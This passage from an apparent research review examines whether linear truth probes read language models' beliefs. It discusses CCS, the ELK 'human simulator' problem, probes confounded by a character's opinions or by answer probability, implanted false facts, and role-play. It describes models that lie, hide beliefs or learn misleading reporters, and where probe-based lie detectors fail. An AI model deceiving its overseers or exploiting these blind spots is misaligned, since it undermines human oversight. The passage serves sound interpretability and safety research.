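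The logistic and mean-difference probes classified the translations about equally well, but in the 13B model, the mean-difference direction learned from cities had about five times the effect of the logistic one. The gap was much smaller in the 70B model, so a logistic probe isn't always a poor guide to what a model uses.

The last row makes the result harder to interpret. Its direction came from text that made no factual claims and differed only in how likely the last word was, yet adding it moved the 13B model 70% of the way from FALSE to TRUE. Truth and likelihood have a correlation of 0.95 for these translations, so making a statement seem likely may be enough to change the answer. As with Othello-GPT, the intervention shows that the model uses a direction, but not what the direction represents. The test also measured only whether the model wrote TRUE or FALSE, which is a much narrower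 effect than giving bad advice, as in the umbrella example.

### More than twenty truth directions

Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, found many perpendicular directions that classify statements with similar accuracy, whereas one might expect a single right direction if a probe reads a belief. He ran CCS repeatedly, requiring each new direction to be perpendicular to all the earlier ones. With a single probe for all datasets, accuracy on UnifiedQA fell only from 92% to 91% on the second run and declined only slightly over twenty runs. Roger also found that random directions averaged 75% on some easy datasets, after choosing the better of the two signs.

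But when Roger removed the mean-difference direction from the activations, both CCS and supervised probes fell to about 50%. The two results seem to conflict, since one suggests at least twenty truth directions and the other only one. Both can happen if, for example, every true statement has the activations (1, 1, 1) and every false one has (−1, −1, −1). Each entry alone separates true from false perfectly, so there are three perpendicular truth directions. Yet removing the mean-difference direction, (1, 1, 1), leaves every statement at (0, 0, 0).

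The fall to 50% is therefore weak evidence that truth has a single direction. Removing the mean difference gives true and false statements the same average, and the guarantee behind linear concept erasure then applies whatever the label is. A commenter on Roger's post made a similar point with artificial data. Roger agreed that the effect wasn't specific to neural networks, but noted that a linear classifier can sometimes still beat 50% after the mean difference is removed, for example when there are outliers.

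Burns, the lead author of the CCS paper, replied under the post that the paper had never claimed to find a unique direction. He cared whether the directions disagreed about which statements were true. If true and false statements form two well-separated clusters in a space with thousands of dimensions, many planes will separate them and give the same answers. He took the removal result as a sign that there was only one truth-like feature. He agreed that nobody knew whether it corresponded to the model's beliefs, and doubted that the models of the time had beliefs "in any deep sense".

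Perpendicular directions can represent the same thing, as Burns says. But Roger's test used datasets on which a supervised probe scored at least 90%, so most successful directions had to agree on those datasets. Two directions that agree on easy film reviews could still differ on statements that the model gets wrong or that people can't judge, which is where disagreements would be important.

### Whose belief is it?

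A probe may also read somebody else's beliefs. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a model that predicts what security cameras will show. Some actions would tamper with the cameras so that everything looks fine on screen when it isn't. The model may represent what really happened, because that helps it predict the video. The problem is to train a "reporter", which has much the same role as a probe, to read this from the model's internal state and answer questions such as whether a diamond is still in its vault.

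People can label the cases they understand. The trouble is that two very different reporters fit those labels perfectly:

| What happened | What the video shows | Human label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe | A diamond | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| A thief took it | An empty vault | Stolen | Stolen | Stolen |
| A thief took it and tampered with the camera | A diamond | Safe, if anyone labels it | Stolen | Safe |

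The direct translator reports what the model represents as having happened, while the human simulator predicts what a person watching the video would conclude. Their answers differ only when the person is fooled. Adding such cases to the training data makes the problem worse if people label them by watching the video, because the human simulator then fits the labels better than the direct translator does.

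Rewarding some general property of good reporters may not rule out the simulator either. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* considers rewarding reporters whose answers depend more on the model's internal state. A reporter could earn this reward by using that state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations a human viewer would consider possible.

Language models learn from human writing, so their activations probably indicate what people would say about a statement. A linear probe is too simple to simulate a person, but it could read this information directly from the activations with a weighted sum.

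Dropping the labels avoids training the probe on human judgements, but it doesn't determine whose opinion the probe finds. Farquhar and colleagues showed this by following each film review in a prompt with a randomly chosen statement that a character called Alice thought it was positive or negative. They ran CCS and two other label-free methods on the activations of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. All three methods predicted Alice's opinion and failed to predict whether the review was positive. The activations still contained some information about the review, but Alice's opinion was more prominent.

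The prompt had described Alice as an expert whom everyone copied, which may have made her opinion unusually prominent. For a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, the researchers had to repeat the opinion several times to get an equally clear result. But a character's opinion can affect what a probe learns even when the prompt never states that opinion for the text being classified. In another experiment, the prompt described only Alice's general attitude, and the task was to identify a text's topic. On texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, learned what Alice would say.

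A supervised probe would learn to ignore Alice's random opinions because they don't help it predict the labels. It would have much more trouble separating the model's knowledge from that of a simulated character who agrees with the labels, such as a typical educated person. Farquhar and colleagues expect the problem of separating the two to persist for future label-free methods.

### Recall and answer probability

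Cheang and colleagues divided the errors of LLaMA-3 8B into two kinds to test their claim that activations mainly reflect recall. Some errors came from a real association, such as naming Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace. Others were close to guesses about people or things the model had learned little about. They told the two apart by blocking the flow of information from the subject's name to the end of the prompt. If this changed the model's output more than it did for the average correct answer, they counted the error as based on an association.

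A probe on the last token distinguished guesses from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.93, but it reached only 0.69 for errors based on associations. This is a serious weakness in an error detector, especially because these errors were most common for well-known subjects, which users are more likely to ask about.

The low score is less clearly a weakness if the probe is meant to read beliefs. A model that has learned to connect Obama with Chicago, and answers that he was born there, may well believe it, and a probe that read this belief perfectly would be marked wrong. When the model guesses, it may have no belief at all, and the probe detects that nothing was recalled. The low score is therefore consistent with a probe that reads beliefs, but equally consistent with one that reads only the strength of associations.

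Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) propose in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* that probes for correctness mostly measure the probability the model assigns to an answer. They group all the texts that give the same answer, such as "Honolulu" and "He was born in Honolulu", into a "basin". The basin's mass is the total probability of those texts.

To test this, they trained probes on pairs of correct and wrong answers, always with the right labels. In one training set, the model gave the correct answers much more probability than the wrong ones. In the other, it gave the wrong answers more. They then used each set of probes to choose answers to the same new questions. The baseline was to choose the answer whose text had the highest average log-probability. Across all four models and three datasets, probes trained on the first set beat this baseline, and probes trained on the second did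 worse.

This result shows that a probe easily learns answer probability, but not that the activations lack information about correctness. The training pairs were chosen for having the largest differences in probability, so probability predicted the labels perfectly. A probe would probably learn any prominent cue that did this, and fail when the cue reversed.

In a more convincing experiment, they trained probes only on pairs of wrong answers, labelled by which answer the model gave the higher probability. On ARC-Challenge, the set of science questions, these probes chose the correct answer 78% of the time for Qwen 2.5 7B, compared with 50% for the baseline. Probes trained on the pairs with the largest differences in probability, regardless of whether the answers were correct, reached 79%. A probe can therefore be good at finding correct answers even when no answer in its training data was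 labelled as correct.

The gain over the baseline is harder to interpret. The probes were trained on probabilities from the model's choice among lettered options, so that choice would be a fairer baseline than the text of each answer. It would also have been a fairer baseline for Armstrong and colleagues.

Yu and colleagues have shown that probes read something close to a model's belief, if belief means the answer to which the model gives the highest probability. But that definition fails when a model lies or plays a part. A model playing Aristotle gives a high probability to the claim that the Sun goes around the Earth, and a probe that followed this probability would not distinguish the part from the model's belief. Safety researchers want a truth probe mainly to detect that difference.

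### Implanted facts

A more direct test is to give a model a false belief and see whether a probe detects it. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) tried this with Llama 3.3 70B. One of the false facts was that cakes are usually baked at 450°F instead of 350°F. In one method, the model's instructions included the false fact and made a convincing case for it. In another, the researchers fine-tuned the model on about 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that presented the fact as true.

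They judged the depth of a belief partly by behaviour. A model that believes the cake fact should use the higher temperature when it writes code for a smart oven, and should allow for it when estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. It should also defend the fact in an argument. The prompted and fine-tuned models both passed the practical tests for most facts. But when challenged, the prompted models often abandoned the false fact, while the fine-tuned models usually kept it unless it contradicted basic knowledge.

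An ordinary truth probe mostly missed this difference. For most kinds of fact, it classified the false version as true and the real one as false in both the prompted and the fine-tuned models. If the prompted models didn't really believe the false facts, the probe may have detected what they were treating as true in that conversation instead of what they believed. This could also be called a temporary belief, since Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how stable a belief must be within a conversation.

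Slocum and colleagues then ran a stricter test. They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in Llama 3.1 8B and trained a probe to separate true from false, labelling the implanted facts by whether they were actually true. They tested the probe on a fact left out of its training data. In the fine-tuned model, the probe classified most of the false facts as false. It misclassified those about events after the model's training data ended, and three of five about plausible earlier events.

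Even when the stricter probe worked, it may not have detected disbelief. Part of its direction responded to how normal a text seemed, and the invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages. The model might believe an implanted fact completely and still represent it as surprising.

A model may have no single belief about some statements for a probe to read. One model that had learned an inverse cube law of gravity used it in physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

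### Role-play

Role-play makes a model say false things without necessarily changing what it believes. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play ten historical figures and five typical people of their eras. When playing Darwin, for example, the model might say that light travels through an invisible "aether". The researchers scaled a truth probe so that the average false statement scored 0 and the average true statement scored 1, then measured how far each kind of training moved the score of false claims the character would have believed.

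They also had the model assert each claim, then challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In another test, they asked a related question to see whether the model reasoned from the claim. For comparison, they tested a model with emergent misalignment on a different set of false claims, many of them harmful.

| Training | Shift in probe score | Defended when challenged | Used in later reasoning |
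|---|---|---|---|
| Answers written in character | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Deeper character training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

(The probe shift for emergent misalignment is for claims that deny or praise historical atrocities, and the one for deeper character training seems to come from an earlier layer, so the shifts aren't strictly comparable.)

Training on answers in character made the model play its part fluently, but it usually gave up its false claims when challenged, and the probe's output barely changed. Both results suggest that the model didn't believe what it was saying. The probe and the behaviour agree less well for the other kinds of training. Deeper character training made the model defend false claims slightly more often than emergent misalignment did, but changed the probe's output less than half as much.

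Prompting alone also had little effect on the probe in the experiments by Sturgeon and colleagues. In those by Slocum and colleagues, prompts made the probe score false facts as true, possibly because they argued for a particular fact, while Sturgeon and colleagues' prompts only described a character. The two studies also placed the statement in different parts of the conversation, but rescoring it in the other position didn't change the role-play results much.

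The probe's scores don't measure belief alone. After the model was trained on answers in character, false claims from the character's era scored 0.43. Training had raised their score by only 0.05, so they started at about 0.38, well above the average false statement. The original model presumably didn't believe in the aether, for example, so the probe seems to respond partly to how plausible a claim sounds. Sturgeon and colleagues warn that it may track likelihood or coherence.

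They also compared the probe with behaviour one claim at a time. The model defended about 7% of claims whose probe score was one standard deviation below average, and 27% of those one standard deviation above. The correlation was only 0.21, but it remained when they used the change in a claim's score during training, so plausibility can't fully explain it. The probe gives some information about whether a model will defend a claim, but much too little to establish whether the model believes that particular claim. Cooney reached a similar conclusion from the models trained to hide a belief, writing that current lie detectors "cannot support high-confidence claims about model beliefs".
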